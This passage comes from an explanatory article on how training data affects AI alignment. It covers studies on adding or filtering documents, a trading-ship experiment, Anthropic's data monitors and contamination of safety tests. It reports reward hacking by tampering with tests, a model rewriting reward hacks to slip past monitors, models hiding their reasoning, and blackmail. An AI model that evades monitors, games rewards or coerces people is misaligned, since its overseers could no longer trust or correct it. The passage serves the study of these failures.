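In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI, and doing both worked about as well as adding alone. Adding documents also lets a developer leave the rest of the corpus unchanged. The examples can be added late in training. After post-training, a model that was given them only in the last 1 per cent of its earlier training made misaligned choices 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent for a model that was given about ten times as many, spread throughout.

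Models trained with added good examples scored slightly lower on general ability, averaging 45 to 47 per cent across seven tests, compared with 49 per cent for the unfiltered model and 48 per cent for the filtered one. The added examples also did not protect models against emergent misalignment after narrow fine-tuning.

Filtering seems to work better for facts than for general tendencies, and a model that has never read about deceptive AI can still deceive. The hyperstition essay argues that a very capable system could work out for itself that power is useful for most goals, and that history has many examples of the strong overpowering the weak. The essay would still leave out stories about psychotic AI characters, but not arguments about why AI might be dangerous. Tice and colleagues see a case for removing certain details, such as how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, because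 a model could use them to tell when someone is watching.

Adding documents also has a weakness, which *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) exposed in an invented world of trading ships. A model had to assign crews to voyages. It could follow a charter, whose rules share the work fairly and never mention price, or pick the cheapest crew. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the right crew under the charter was also the cheapest.

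When the charter later favoured a crew other than the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning, but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones in which the cheapest crew was chosen despite the charter. The model then followed the charter 13 per cent of the time. The effect was smaller for a model trained on documents about profit. When 2 per cent of its examples favoured the charter, its profitable choices fell from 92 to 46 per cent.

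A likely reason is that the other 98 per cent of examples fitted both rules equally well. They trained the model to assign crews but did little to favour either rule, so the few examples that distinguished the rules had a large influence. The change was also hard to detect by talking to the model, because it could still recall the charter and endorsed it about as often as before.

The documents also did not reliably teach the models rules that fine-tuning left out. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of five of the charter's seven clauses and tested them on the other two, which only the documents covered. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two clauses 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent without the documents. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the figures were 37 and 26 per cent. This matters because developers hope that added documents will guide a model in situations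 for which they can't provide examples.

The shipping world is simple, and the researchers ran most versions only once, but their results help reconcile the other studies. Anthropic combined its documents with safety training that encouraged the same behaviour, and the benefit lasted through reinforcement learning. OpenAI used no safety training, and the difference between good and bad examples mostly faded. Added documents seem to work best when later training is consistent with them, so a developer who relies on them still has to vet the later data.

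### How Anthropic checks its training data

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, describes such vetting in unusual detail. The company checks its reinforcement learning tasks before training. During training, AI monitors read the model's attempts, and the same tools filter the fine-tuning data. They look especially for reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without properly doing the task, for example by tampering with the tests that grade its code.

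To find out how much the monitors miss, Anthropic gave them examples of known problems. They reliably detected every dataset that earlier research had linked to emergent misalignment, and about 90 per cent of the reward hacks. In one hack they missed, the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that an automatic grader accepted it. The company then had Mythos Preview rewrite examples the monitors had caught, to make them harder to detect. Mythos Preview never hid a hack completely in one attempt. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, it got about 40 per cent of the hacks below the threshold for a serious warning.

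These figures come from problems that Anthropic already knew about. Some of its worst data may also look harmless. Chen (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, reports that reading a dataset often does not reveal whether it will make a model misaligned, and that leading AI models predict this poorly when simply asked. Removing examples that a forecasting system flagged usually improved a model's answers to multiple-choice questions, but it was unclear whether this helped in open conversation.

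Anthropic accepts that its monitors can't detect every kind of misalignment. It says some kinds would leave no trace in post-training data, including habits left over from pretraining. It believes such habits caused the blackmail, the best-known failure of its models. The company considers them less dangerous for now because it does not expect them to add up to a consistent plan.

The report also discloses that some faulty tasks passed the checks before training. In about 8 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes, a technical error gave the software that assigns rewards access to the model's private reasoning. Anthropic normally avoids this because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide what it is doing. The error also affected two earlier models, and the company does not know how much it changed any of the three models.

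Contamination is a separate worry, since a model trained on a safety test may pass it without being safe. For public test sets, Anthropic searches for canary strings, which are unusual sequences of characters that test makers put in their files so that developers can find and exclude those files. This search misses copies without the string and articles that describe the test in other words. Kutasov and colleagues avoided the problem by using models pretrained before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. Later models may well have trained on text about it, which makes a perfect score on that test less reassuring.

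Admissions like these are fairly credible, because a company has little reason to invent faults in its own product. Anthropic's comparisons of training data are also useful evidence, since outsiders can't run them on a model like Claude. But Anthropic chose which experiments to publish and removed some passages from the risk report, and nobody outside the company can retrain Claude without the science fiction in its training data. Tice and colleagues released their models, documents and questions, so OpenAI could test the same documents on a stronger model, and it found that much of the effect disappeared.
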